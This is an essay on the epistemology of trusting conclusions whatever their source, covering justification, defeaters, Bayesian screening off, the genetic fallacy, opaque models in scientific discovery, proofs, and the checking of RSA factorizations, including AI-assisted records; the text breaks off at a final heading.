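# What makes a conclusion epistemically trustworthy regardless of its source

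## Justification, truth and the grounds for believing a conclusion

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief, including what entitles someone to accept a conclusion and whether that depends on who or what produced it. People have long faced these questions about witnesses and experts, and they now face them about computer programs too. In philosophy, a belief's justification is whatever makes it reasonable to hold. In these terms, a conclusion is trustworthy when its justification is strong enough to make believing it reasonable.

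Suppose four people believe the same thing about some large number N: that it is prime, meaning that no whole number except 1 and N itself divides it. (Whole numbers above 1 that are not prime are composite.)

- The prover has worked through a proof, in which each step follows from the ones before.
- The tester has put N through a test that composite numbers usually fail, many times over, and N has passed every time.
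- The user typed N into a program and read off the answer. She has no idea what the program computes, but its answers have been right before.
- The hearer asked a mathematician, who said that N is prime.

The four main grounds on which people accept conclusions are proof, testing, the reliability of a method and someone's word. These grounds often depend on one another. For example, a mathematician may use a program that runs a series of random trials, and anyone who takes the mathematician's word for the result is then relying, through the mathematician and the program, on those trials.

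The tester uses a random sampling procedure that Rabin published in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality* (1980). To test a number N, the tester writes N − 1 as 2^s × d, with d odd, then picks a random number a below N, raises it to the power d, and keeps the remainder on division by N. The tester then squares that remainder s − 1 times, keeping the remainder on division by N each time. If N is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is N − 1, so any a that gives neither result proves that N is composite. For example, 221 is 13 × 17, and 220 is 2^2 × 55. Choosing a = 174 gives the remainders 47 and 220, which fit the pattern for a prime, but choosing a = 137 gives 188 and 205, which prove that 221 is composite.

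Rabin's test can therefore be wrong only when it declares a number prime. *Primality Testing Revisited*, a paper on the test's use in the computer algebra system Axiom, puts the chance that a composite number passes a single round at no more than a quarter. The chance that it passes twenty independent rounds is then below one in a trillion. Many mathematicians still rank this below a proof, however high the certainty. The philosopher Fallis (1998) reported in *Probabilistic proofs*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, that a large number of them had said so in print. If they are right, proof and testing must differ in more than how probable they make the conclusion.

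The tester is only a rough model of someone who tests a claim against the world, because the figure of one quarter comes from a theorem. A biologist who sees one white swan after another has no theorem about how often a false generalization would survive that many sightings.

### Justification, truth and knowledge

A belief can be true without justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005) gives the example of Hal, a hypochondriac who cannot help believing that he has a fatal illness, and who happens to have one. It also describes a justified belief that is false. Julia believes that her birthday is July 15 because her birth certificate, her medical records and her whole family agree on it. The date is wrong because someone made a mistake when she was born, but it would be unreasonable for her to believe any other.

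*Primality Testing Revisited* cites the 29-digit number 56897193526942024370326972321, which passes Rabin's primality test for every base in one fixed set. The number is composite, the product of 137716125329053 and 413148375987157. A program that tried only the bases in that set, and never random ones, could have an excellent record and would still report this number as prime. A user who knew only the program's record would have good grounds for believing that the number is prime, though it is not.

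Philosophers disagree about what Julia has and Hal lacks. On one definition, people are justified in a belief when they have no obligation to refrain from it, much as someone may be justified in lying to a person who had no business asking. A rival definition requires that they hold the belief in a way that makes it sufficiently likely to be true. Someone who grew up in an isolated community full of errors that nobody there could detect meets the first definition because she neglects no duty, but she fails the second because her beliefs are not likely to be true. For anyone deciding whether to rely on an answer, the likelihood that it is true surely matters more than whether the person who gave it did her best.

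The traditional analysis of knowledge has three conditions: the claim is true, the person believes it, and the person has justification for believing it. Gettier (1963) attacked this analysis in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, and most philosophers think he succeeded. A standard example appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology*. Smith sees his colleague Jones drive a Ford to work every day, hears him talk about the joys of owning it, and concludes that someone in the office owns a Ford. Jones is only pretending to own one, but Brown, who works in the same office, does own a Ford, and Smith doesn't know this. Smith's belief is true and he has good evidence for it, yet few people would call it knowledge.

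A person with good evidence and a reliable method can still be right by luck. For example, Henry, who has good eyesight, drives through a district full of barn façades, happens to look at the one real barn, and believes that he sees a barn.

Philosophers still have not agreed on a repair. This may matter less in practice than it seems, because Smith and Henry cannot tell their situations from ordinary ones. They can, however, improve their justification by checking the Ford's papers or walking around the barn.

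### Having grounds and believing on them

Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* describes two jurors who have both followed a trial closely and have good evidence that the defendant is guilty. Miss Knowit believes he is guilty because of the evidence, while Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Both have propositional justification, which means that good grounds for the belief are available to them. Only Miss Knowit also has doxastic justification (from the Greek *doxa*, belief), because she bases her belief on those grounds.

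On the standard view, doxastic justification requires only that a person have a good ground for a belief and base the belief on it. Turri thinks this leaves out how the person uses the ground, just as good lumber does not guarantee a well-built deck. In his example, Mr. Ponens and Mr. Lacy both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the Spurs will play the Pistons, and both infer that the Spurs will win. Ponens reasons in the normal way, but Lacy follows a rule that lets him infer anything from any two premises, so his reasoning is worthless even though he has the same premises and conclusion as Ponens.

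A person's reason for believing a conclusion matters when they pass it on to someone else. A mathematician could have a sound proof of a theorem but believe the theorem because of a dream. This wouldn't affect a reader who works through the proof, but a reader who only takes the mathematician's word would have a belief that rests on the dream.

### A priori and empirical justification

Some claims need no observation to support them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* illustrates this with pairs of examples. Understanding "2 + 2 = 4" and thinking about it is enough to give someone a reason to believe it, which is called a priori justification. The claim that two quarts of any liquid added to two quarts of any liquid make four quarts requires measurement, so its justification is empirical (or a posteriori). That claim is also false, because water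 and alcohol lose a little volume when mixed.

Immanuel Kant gave the distinction between a priori and empirical knowledge its classic form. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge, A Priori* explains that his distinction concerns how a belief is justified, not how someone came to hold it. A child may learn from a teacher that 7 + 5 = 12, but the sum is still a priori because anyone who understands it can work it out by thought alone.

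A priori justification is fallible. Kant was perhaps justified a priori in believing that every event has a cause, though many physicists now reject that claim. Empirical evidence can also undo a priori justification. In an example from the philosopher John Hawthorne, a person works carefully through a proof and then gets evidence that he is mad, or hears from experts that the proof is probably mistaken.

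Of the four believers, only the prover clearly has a priori justification. The tester's justification depends on her having picked her values of a at random, which she cannot establish by thinking about N. The user's depends on observations of how the program has performed. The hearer's case is less clear because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, testimony mainly transmits whichever kind of justification the speaker has. A mathematician with a proof might therefore pass on a priori justification to someone who could not follow the proof.

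### Must the believer have access to the grounds?

Suppose two people use the same highly reliable program. One has kept track of its answers for years. The other installed it this morning, knows nothing about it, and believes whatever appears on the screen. Internalists hold that the grounds of a justified belief must be accessible to the believer, so only the long-time user has such grounds. Externalists reject this requirement. On the best-known externalist view, reliabilism, a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. On a simple version of that view, both users are equally justified in believing the program's answers.

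In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee (2001) use everyday examples to argue for internalism, the view that justification depends on what is in the believer's mind. They do not require that she be able to reach all of it by reflection. In one example, Bob and Ray sit in an air-conditioned lobby and believe that it is very warm today because yesterday's paper forecast it. When Bob steps outside and feels the heat, his belief becomes better justified than Ray's. In another, an expert and a novice get the same look at a woodpecker, but only the expert has good reason to say what it is. In each pair, the difference in justification comes with a difference in what is in the two people's minds. Feldman and Conee grant that a handful of such examples supports internalism without establishing it.

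A standard example against externalism is Laurence BonJour's Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power. He comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks the belief is irrational because, from Norman's perspective, it can be no better than a hunch. In *Radical Externalism*, Srinivasan answers with a case of the same structure. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist. She cannot point to anything he did, but he is racist, and she was responding unconsciously to subtle differences in how he treated her. Srinivasan expects most people to say that Nour's belief is justified. If it is, Norman's should be too. An internalist could say that a strong hunch is enough to justify both beliefs, but then a strong hunch would also justify believing that one's lottery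 ticket will win.

The case of Nour is strong, though some of the disagreement may come from treating two questions as one. A person deciding what to believe can use only what she has access to. Someone who assesses Norman or the program from outside, and who has the record, can check how often the answers are right. The philosopher David Armstrong made a similar point for the externalists when he said that a correct definition of an albino may not help anyone find albinos.

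### Two ways to lose a justification

Most justification is provisional, because new information can remove or weaken it. Such information is called a defeater. One of the two kinds Pollock distinguishes in *Defeasible Reasoning* is the rebutting defeater, which counts against the conclusion itself. Suppose someone has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. If she then sees a black swan, she must give up the generalization, but not her belief that the earlier swans were white. In a deductive argument, by contrast, nobody can rationally drop the conclusion and keep all the premises.

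An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that a ground supports its conclusion. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist named Herbert says that not all swans are white, and Simon, whom the listener considers very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert's statement no longer supports his claim about swans, but Simon has given no reason to think the claim false. In Srinivasan's example, a gallery visitor sees a sculpture that looks red, and an assistant tells her that a hidden red lamp is shining on it. The sculpture may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a reason to think so.

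A factor of N would be a decisive rebutting defeater for the belief that N is prime. Discovering that the program tries only a fixed set of values would be an undercutting defeater. Evidence that a source is unreliable is usually undercutting, since Herbert's incompetence is no evidence that all swans are white. Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If Simon turns out to know nothing about Herbert, Herbert's testimony counts as evidence again.

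### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the trusted party. Either can exist without the other. A client who finds that a financial adviser's references are all excellent may have good reason to trust him, but the adviser may still be a thief. Surveys of how much people trust doctors or software therefore measure people's attitudes, not whether the doctors or software are trustworthy.

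The philosopher O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, adds that sensible trust is specific. For example, she might trust a schoolteacher to teach her child arithmetic but not citizenship. She also writes, "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." The prover need not trust anybody else about N, although she depends on her own attention and memory.

Many philosophers would say that the user relies on her program rather than strictly trusting it, just as people rely on an alarm clock. If the clock fails, its owner may be disappointed but has not been betrayed. A trustworthy person must be willing as well as competent to do what others count on them for. Reliance is enough for deciding whether to believe an answer about N, and that decision should depend on how good the program is at questions of that kind.

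### Two readings of "regardless of its source"

On a source-blind reading, "regardless of its source" means that a person can assess the grounds for a conclusion without knowing where it came from, as with a proof on an unsigned sheet of paper. On a single-standard reading, it means that the same grounds justify the same degree of belief whether a human or a machine supplied them. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) described universalism, one of the norms that scientists consider binding, which requires them to judge claims by impersonal criteria fixed in advance.

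Judging a conclusion regardless of its source can mean ignoring the source or applying the same standard to every source. Ignoring the source is impossible when weighing a track record, because the assessor must know whose record it is, but the same standard can still apply to everyone. If a program and a mathematician have each been right about 990 of 1,000 comparable numbers, and nothing else is known about either, their next answers deserve equal confidence.

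The opposite split also occurs. A referee may find no fault in an anonymous proof, then learn that a program wrote it and ask for checks he would never ask of a colleague. He could assess the proof without knowing its source, but he holds programs and colleagues to different standards. This is unreasonable unless the proof's origin is an undercutting defeater, as it would be if programs of that kind tend to make mistakes that referees miss.

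## When the source of a conclusion matters and when it does not

A referee who asks for extra checks after learning that a program wrote a proof may be committing the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin when the origin is irrelevant. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of someone saying that a senator's reasons must be faulty because she got the idea from a dream. People can also make this mistake in a claim's favor. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician whose position on gun control costs her campaign contributions. Her courage may be admirable, but it doesn't make her position correct.

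Klement accepts some reasoning from a belief's origin. If a belief about a cat comes from someone with good eyesight who saw the cat from a few feet away in daylight, it is probably true. It is harder to argue from a belief's origin that the belief is false. A toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random is right about half the time, so learning that a belief came from the toy is no reason to think it false. It would be a reason only if the toy were wrong much more often than right, and few sources are wrong that often.

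How much the source matters also depends on whether it has offered testimony or an argument. A liar's word deserves little credit, but a liar can still give a valid argument, as Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* points out.

### Discovery and justification

In 1865 the German chemist August Kekulé proposed that the six carbon atoms of benzene form a ring. Twenty-five years later, at a celebration in Berlin, he said the idea had come to him as he dozed by the fire and saw chains of atoms twisting like snakes, one of which seized its own tail. *It Began with a Daydream* (Rocke, 2015) dates the dream to early 1862, if it happened as he described it.

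Kekulé's 1865 paper did not mention the dream. Chemists could draw more than 200 structures that fit benzene's formula, and he needed evidence for one of them. If the carbon atoms form a symmetrical ring with one hydrogen atom on each, then replacing any one hydrogen gives the same compound. Replacing two gives three possible compounds, because the replacements can be neighbors, have one carbon between them or sit opposite each other. By 1864 chemists were finding this pattern. In 1862, however, they had believed that benzene itself came in two forms, and Rocke says that this "fact" would have ruled out the ring hypothesis. The idea therefore went from unjustified to justified in about two years, while its origin stayed the same.

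Some scholars doubt that Kekulé had the dream, and one has called him a fraud. Rocke is inclined to believe him, but whether he had the dream doesn't affect whether his structure for benzene is correct. Kekulé warned his audience not to publish their dreams before examining them with a waking mind, as Hafner (1979) recounts in *August Kekulé—The Architect of Chemistry*.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave this distinction its usual names, the context of discovery and the context of justification. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he left the study of how people actually think to psychology. He held that epistemology should study a "rational reconstruction", a series of logical steps that could lead from the starting point to the conclusion. A mathematician's published proof is close to a rational reconstruction because it leaves out the false starts.

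Reichenbach also said in 1951 that no logical rules could yield a "discovery machine" to replace the genius (quoted in Arabatzis, 2006, *On the inextricability of the context of discovery*). Computer programs have since helped to produce publishable results in astronomy, ecology and cancer research, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*. So Reichenbach was probably too pessimistic about machines, but someone still has to justify what a machine discovers.

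The distinction has had many critics. Norwood Hanson argued that discovery has its own logic, in which scientists notice that a certain type of hypothesis would explain something surprising, and so have reason to develop a hypothesis of that type. This seems right, but many hypotheses can explain the same surprise, so the reasoning supports working on a hypothesis rather than believing it. Thomas Kuhn argued that discoveries are extended processes. For example, nobody can name the moment between 1774 and 1777 when someone discovered oxygen, because Priestley isolated the gas without recognizing it as a new one and Lavoisier later reinterpreted it. The philosopher Hoyningen-Huene recalls that many philosophers concluded Kuhn had misunderstood the distinction.

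A more serious difficulty is that the way someone reaches a conclusion is sometimes also the evidence for it. Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton both described methods that were supposed to lead to new knowledge and validate it at the same time. In Rabin's primality test, the evidence that N is prime consists of the trials the tester ran to reach that conclusion, and nobody can say how strong that evidence is without knowing how she picked her numbers.

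Hoyningen-Huene's "lean" version of the distinction avoids this difficulty. As Aufrecht (2018) explains in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, it separates the question of how someone came to accept a claim from the question of whether the claim is justified, and leaves open whether that history helps to answer the second question. Aufrecht shows that Reichenbach meant something slightly different, because his reconstructions describe a scientist's argument and may include the scientist's errors. But the lean version is more useful here, and probability theory offers a precise way to say when the history matters.

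### Screening off

Let H be a claim, E the evidence for it and S a fact about its source. E screens off S from H when

P(H|E,S) = P(H|E),

where P(H|E) means the probability of H given E. In other words, once someone knows the evidence, learning the source no longer changes how probable the claim is.

Yudkowsky (2007), in the blog post *Argument Screens Off Authority*, illustrates this with a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the sidewalk is slippery 90% of the time the sprinkler is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should assign a 9% probability that the sidewalk is slippery. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change this, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler.

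Yudkowsky thinks authority is related to truth in a similarly indirect way. True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts believe the claims because of those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, and someone who already has the arguments doesn't need the sign. In his example, Arthur hears surprising claims about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and from Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent. On their word alone, Arthur gives Barry's claim a probability of 90% and Charles's 10%. If both then present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, Arthur should consider Barry's claim only slightly more probable than Charles's, if at all.

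This works only if Arthur can follow the arguments, and if they include everything that the speakers relied on. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can eliminate reliance on authority. A better authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and judging a single step of an argument may take decades of experience. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than if he made it himself. He also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, where the algebra was enough to show that Jaynes was wrong.

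### How good the check has to be

Suppose an expert and a crank each submit a proof of a theorem. Before anyone reads them, the expert's proof has a probability of 0.9 of being valid, and the crank's has a probability of 0.01. (An invalid proof can have a true conclusion, but set that aside.) A referee's check passes 99% of valid proofs and 5% of invalid ones, so a pass is 0.99/0.05 = 19.8 times more probable if the proof is valid than if it is not. This number is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

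odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio.

The expert's odds rise from 9 to 178.2, a probability of about 0.994. The crank's odds rise from 1/99 to 0.2, a probability of about 0.17. The table also shows the results of failing this check and of passing a stricter one that still passes 99% of valid proofs but only one invalid proof in a million.

| | Expert's proof | Crank's proof |
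| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any check | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Passes the referee's check | 0.994 | 0.17 |
| Fails the referee's check | 0.087 | 0.0001 |
| Passes the strict check | 0.9999999 | 0.9999 |

If an expert's proof and a crank's proof both pass a referee's check, a reader should believe the expert's and still doubt the crank's. This applies the same standard to both, since passing multiplies each proof's odds of being valid by the same likelihood ratio. The expert's proof ends with higher odds because it started with higher odds. But if the expert's proof fails and the crank's passes, the check outweighs reputation, and the crank's proof is about twice as likely to be valid as the expert's.

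The strict check leaves a gap of only about one in ten thousand between them. A check screens off the source more fully as its rate of false passes approaches zero, and the gap closes completely only if the check never passes an invalid proof. It may still reject many valid proofs. If it passed half of all valid proofs and no invalid ones, every pass would be conclusive.

These figures assume that the check catches everyone's mistakes equally well. Suppose instead that a program writes proofs so fluent that referees pass half of the invalid ones. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.98, and passing the check raises the probability that a proof is valid from 0.9 to about 0.947 instead of 0.994. A referee who knows this has good reason to ask for extra checks and commits no fallacy by doing so.

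### Selected arguments and arguments too hard to judge

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them, and Yudkowsky agreed. The problem is worse when the source chooses what to show. Suppose trials give a positive result for 80% of effective drugs and 5% of useless ones. If a company runs one trial and reports a positive result, the likelihood ratio is 16. If it runs twenty independent trials and reports only a positive one, the ratio falls to about 1.6, because even a useless drug has a 64% chance of at least one positive result in twenty. The two reports could be worded identically, so a reader can't judge how strong the evidence is without knowing how the company chose what to report.

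Selecting among attempts is harmless when the check is infallible. A valid proof is still valid if its author threw away a million failed attempts first. But a program that submitted a hundred independent invalid proofs would have a better than 99% chance of getting at least one past the referee, and about a one in ten thousand chance of getting one past the strict check. Anyone who uses a fallible check on a source that can easily try again therefore needs to know how many attempts it made.

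A reader's own judgment is also a check, but it may be a poor one. Suppose a reader finds 60% of valid proofs convincing, but also 50% of invalid ones. Finding a proof convincing then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, which raises the probability that the expert's proof is valid from 0.9 to about 0.915, and the crank's from 0.01 to about 0.012. Because these changes are so small, this reader should rely almost entirely on the source.

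But people may not know how poor their judgment is. Yudkowsky thinks people usually give authority too much credence when they can partly evaluate the arguments. Another commenter thought in 2024 that much of the public now gives it too little, because popular cranks are skilled at rhetoric and their audiences wrongly believe they understand the technical arguments. Both could be right about different people. A single flaw can ruin an argument, so people who follow most of it can still misjudge it.

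### Debunking arguments

Some arguments use the history of a belief against it. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"*, a psychology paper, sets out the usual form:

1. The process that explains our belief in X would have led us to believe X whether or not X was true.
2. If we learn that we would believe X whether or not it was true, we should abandon the belief.
3. So we should abandon our belief in X.

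In the paper's example, someone believes that sunlight is extremely dangerous, then learns that she has a virus that makes people believe this. She is equally likely to believe it whether or not sunlight is dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her belief is not evidence about sunlight.

A successful debunking argument is an undercutting defeater, so it doesn't show that the belief is false. It leaves the claim with whatever probability the other evidence gives it. That probability may be about a half for a yes-or-no question, but it is close to zero for a detailed prophecy. If the other evidence is good, the debunking makes little difference. Kekulé might have dreamed of the snake whatever the structure of benzene, but that doesn't weaken the evidence from the compounds.

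Explaining what caused a belief does not always debunk it. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) gives the example of someone who believes that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it.

The most disputed debunking arguments concern evolution and morality. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) describes how opinion about natural beliefs has changed. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid held that people should have more confidence in a belief they formed naturally, before they could reason or learn it from others. This made sense if a benevolent God had designed human nature. Philosophers now often treat evolution as a distorting influence that might have led people to hold certain moral beliefs whether or not they were true.

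*Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* (2017) replies that if people sometimes hold moral beliefs because they have recognized good reasons for them, a purely evolutionary explanation is incomplete, as it would be for competent mathematical beliefs. Evolution probably favored counting correctly, since a person who miscounted lions would have been worse off. It is much less clear that evolution favored correct moral beliefs. But the reply assumes that there are moral truths for people to recognize, which many debunkers doubt. The argument is therefore unlikely to move either side very far until they settle that question.

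### Opaque models as a source of hypotheses

Scientists now get hypotheses from neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal weights. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes the training of such a network from the trained network. Students in a first machine learning course often write the training procedure themselves, but nobody can survey all the factors relevant to justifying the trained network's output, a condition philosophers call epistemic opacity.

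In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) uses two cases to argue that this opacity is often harmless. It matters when scientists treat the output as a finding, but not when the output only points them toward a hypothesis that they then justify by other means.

One case comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometric properties and an algebraic quantity called its signature, but did not know what the connection was. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, where chance would give about 25%. They then measured which inputs contributed most to its accuracy, and three stood out. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured a relation between slope and signature. They constructed examples that broke their first version,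 and refined it into a theorem: there is a constant c such that every knot K of a large class, the hyperbolic knots, satisfies

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)^−3,

where σ is the signature, and vol and inj are two further geometric quantities. The proof makes no use of the network, so the network's opacity takes nothing away from it. Someone might object that measuring the inputs' contributions made the network partly transparent. Duede replies that the mathematicians could have found the same three inputs by trying out combinations, only more slowly.

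The other case concerns the locations of aftershocks. Duede compares forecasts using a score where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect forecast gets 1. The best existing theory scored 0.583, and a trained network scored 0.85. Geophysicists compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three of them, including the maximum change in shear stress, explained nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Nobody had thought these quantities were relevant. In Duede's view, the justification for the reworked theory doesn't depend on the network, because the theory fits physical principles, helps to explain aftershocks and predicts them better than the old theory.

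Duede is clearly right about the knots, since once a conjecture has been proved, how it was found has almost no bearing on whether to believe it. The earthquake case is less clear. The geophysicists searched many quantities for those that matched the network's forecasts, and the network had learned from past earthquakes. If they then tested the theory on the same earthquakes, its success would partly reflect the search, as with the company that reports one trial in twenty. Duede himself requires that a hypothesis be justified by means distinct from those that produced it, and for an empirical theory this surely means using fresh data.

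An opaque network can also do harm without leading scientists to accept a false theory. Scientists who follow its suggestions spend less time on other ideas, and may never find out which true hypotheses they neglected as a result. Duede thinks a good record of accuracy is enough to justify using a network to decide what to pursue. That seems reasonable, since every guide to research takes time away from other ideas.

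His argument is narrower than its title might suggest. It does not cover medical diagnosis, where a doctor acts on the output, or protein folding, where the shape a network predicts is itself the finding. He thinks past accuracy in such cases usually falls short of what scientific disciplines require. A biologist who measures a protein's shape in the laboratory no longer depends on the network. But predictions are valuable in large part because they make measurement unnecessary, and for an unmeasured protein, the network's record on other proteins may be the best evidence available.

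## Deductive validity and what a proof guarantees

We can trust the theorem about knots without trusting the network that led to it, because mathematicians proved it. A proof is a deductively valid argument, which means that if its premises are true, its conclusion cannot be false. Validity doesn't guarantee that the premises are true. A valid argument whose premises are all true is called sound, and its conclusion is always true.

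In the seventeenth century the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat believed that every number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime. The first five, 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, are indeed prime. Anyone who shared his belief could argue:

1. Every number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime.
2. 2^32 + 1 has that form, with n = 5.
3. So 2^32 + 1 is prime.

This argument is valid but unsound. Leonhard Euler discovered in 1732 that 2^32 + 1 = 641 × 6,700,417, so the first premise and the conclusion are both false.

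Suppose someone argues that 65,537 is prime because 3, 5, 17 and 257 are. The premises and the conclusion are all true, but the argument is invalid because the premises don't rule out that 65,537 is composite. Applied to the next number in the sequence, the same reasoning leads from five true premises to the false conclusion that 2^32 + 1 is prime.

### What deduction preserves

Someone who believes a conclusion only because it follows from certain premises should be no more confident in it than in those premises taken together. If each of two premises has a probability of 0.9, the chance that at least one is false is at most 0.2, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.8. With ten such premises, validity alone no longer guarantees the conclusion any probability at all. (It may still be probable for other reasons.)

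Deduction can teach people a great deal, since few see everything that follows from what they already believe. But it cannot supply support that the premises lack. "N is prime, so N is prime" is valid, and sound if N is prime, but it gives no one a reason to believe that N is prime.

Rabin's random test is a version of an earlier one by Gary Miller, who proved in 1976 that testing a definite, fairly small set of bases settles whether N is prime if a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, is true. Eric Bach later showed that the bases up to 2(ln N)^2 suffice. For decades, a number that passed for all of these bases was only as certain to be prime as the hypothesis was to be true. Miller's deduction doesn't support the hypothesis, but if the hypothesis were proved, every such pass would prove that the number is prime.

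Adding premises never makes a valid argument invalid. If the conclusion is true in every possible situation where the original premises are true, it is also true in any of those situations where a further premise is true. By contrast, a new observation can undo the support that earlier ones gave to a generalization, as when someone sees a black swan after a thousand white swans have supported the claim that all swans are white.

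A valid argument stays valid when premises are added, but the new premises can remove the reason to believe its conclusion. Suppose someone adds "641 divides 2^32 + 1" to the premises of the argument from Fermat's belief. The premises now contradict one another. In standard logic every conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so the argument's validity gives no reason to believe its conclusion. A person who learns of this divisor should give up the first premise.

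### Finding and checking

Euler's factorization is easy to check by hand:

6,700,417 × 641 = 4,020,250,200 + 268,016,680 + 6,700,417 = 4,294,967,297 = 2^32 + 1.

Finding the factor 641 of 2^32 + 1 is harder than checking it. Someone who tries the primes in order reaches 641 on the 116th attempt. Euler proved that any prime factor of this number must be one more than a multiple of 64, which makes 641 only the fifth prime to try. A reader can check the multiplication without knowing either method.

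The gap in difficulty between finding a number's prime factors and checking them grows quickly with the size of the number, and RSA encryption depends on this gap. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can read the encrypted messages. In 1991, RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge. A team from France and the United States factored one of them, the 250-digit RSA-250, in 2020. The computation took the equivalent of 2,700 years on one processor core, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020).

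Two larger factorizations followed in September 2026, both with help from AI. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on September 3. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) gives its size as 260 decimal digits, or 862 bits. Lu used a known algorithm, the general number field sieve. To factor a number N, it looks for two numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. N then divides (x − y)(x + y), and often one of N's prime factors divides x − y and the other divides x + y. For N = 221, the numbers 15 and 2 work, because 15² − 2² = (15 − 2)(15 + 2) = 13 × 17 = 221.

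For RSA-260, Lu's computers gathered about 13.85 billion relations, from which the algorithm builds such a pair, and combined them using a matrix with about 656 million rows. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that this took about 4,900 days of graphics chip (GPU) time, spread over enough chips to finish in roughly two weeks, and cost an estimated $414,000. Cognition's AI agents, called Devin, helped write and tune the code.

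The second record came 16 days after the first (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored RSA-896, an 896-bit number with 270 decimal digits. He used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics chips, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*).

In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) published the number RSA-896 and its two 135-digit factors. Multiplying the factors by hand would take 18,225 single-digit multiplications, but a computer does it almost instantly. A reader can partly check the result using only the last three digits. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, which ends in 391, as RSA-896 does. Many wrong answers would fail this check.

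When Lu posted a 130-digit number with the words "divides RSA-260", anyone could confirm his answer with one division, without a reliable account of how he had found it. He said, perhaps as a joke, that he had used pencil and paper. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that he had seemingly not used AI. Its guess was that he had tried primes at random, which could not have worked because there are more than 10^127 primes with 130 digits. Lu did not publish his technical account until six days after finding the factors.

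But the division confirms only the answer. It doesn't show that Devin helped Lu or that Weis's run took ten days, so readers must rely on people's reports for those claims. It also doesn't show whether the factors are prime. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, lists the larger factor of RSA-260 as a prime, but establishing that takes a separate test or proof.

Someone can prove that a secret method works by publishing a result that is hard to find but easy to check. In late November 2026, rumors spread that an American AI lab had broken RSA-2048, the key size in common use, and Elon Musk said he had heard this from a few people. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* found that no lab had publicly claimed such a break. A lab that had broken RSA-2048 could have proved it by publishing the factors of the 2,048-bit number on the challenge list,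 without revealing how it found them. The lack of published factors doesn't prove that nobody has them, since a lab might have good reasons to keep quiet.

Many mathematical claims have no such quick check. In 1992 Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance proved that a certain randomized algorithm factors any number N in an expected time of about

exp((ln N)^(1/2) · (ln ln N)^(1/2)),

leaving out smaller terms. In November 2026 Google reported that Cogentic, its system of AI agents, had proved a bound that Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) gives in shorthand, and which amounts to about

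exp(105 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

These claims cover every N, so no single calculation can confirm them, and a reader has to check the proofs. When Exame wrote about Cogentic's proof, Google had not yet published the version that a computer can check.

It also matters exactly what a proof establishes. The second bound grows more slowly, but because of its factor of 105, on these formulas it becomes lower than the first only when N has more than ten trillion digits. It therefore gives no one a faster way to factor an RSA key. Conversely, the number field sieve is fast in practice, although its usual running-time estimate rests on unproved assumptions. Those assumptions don't affect whether the factors that Lu and Weis found with it are correct.

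### Hume on long demonstrations

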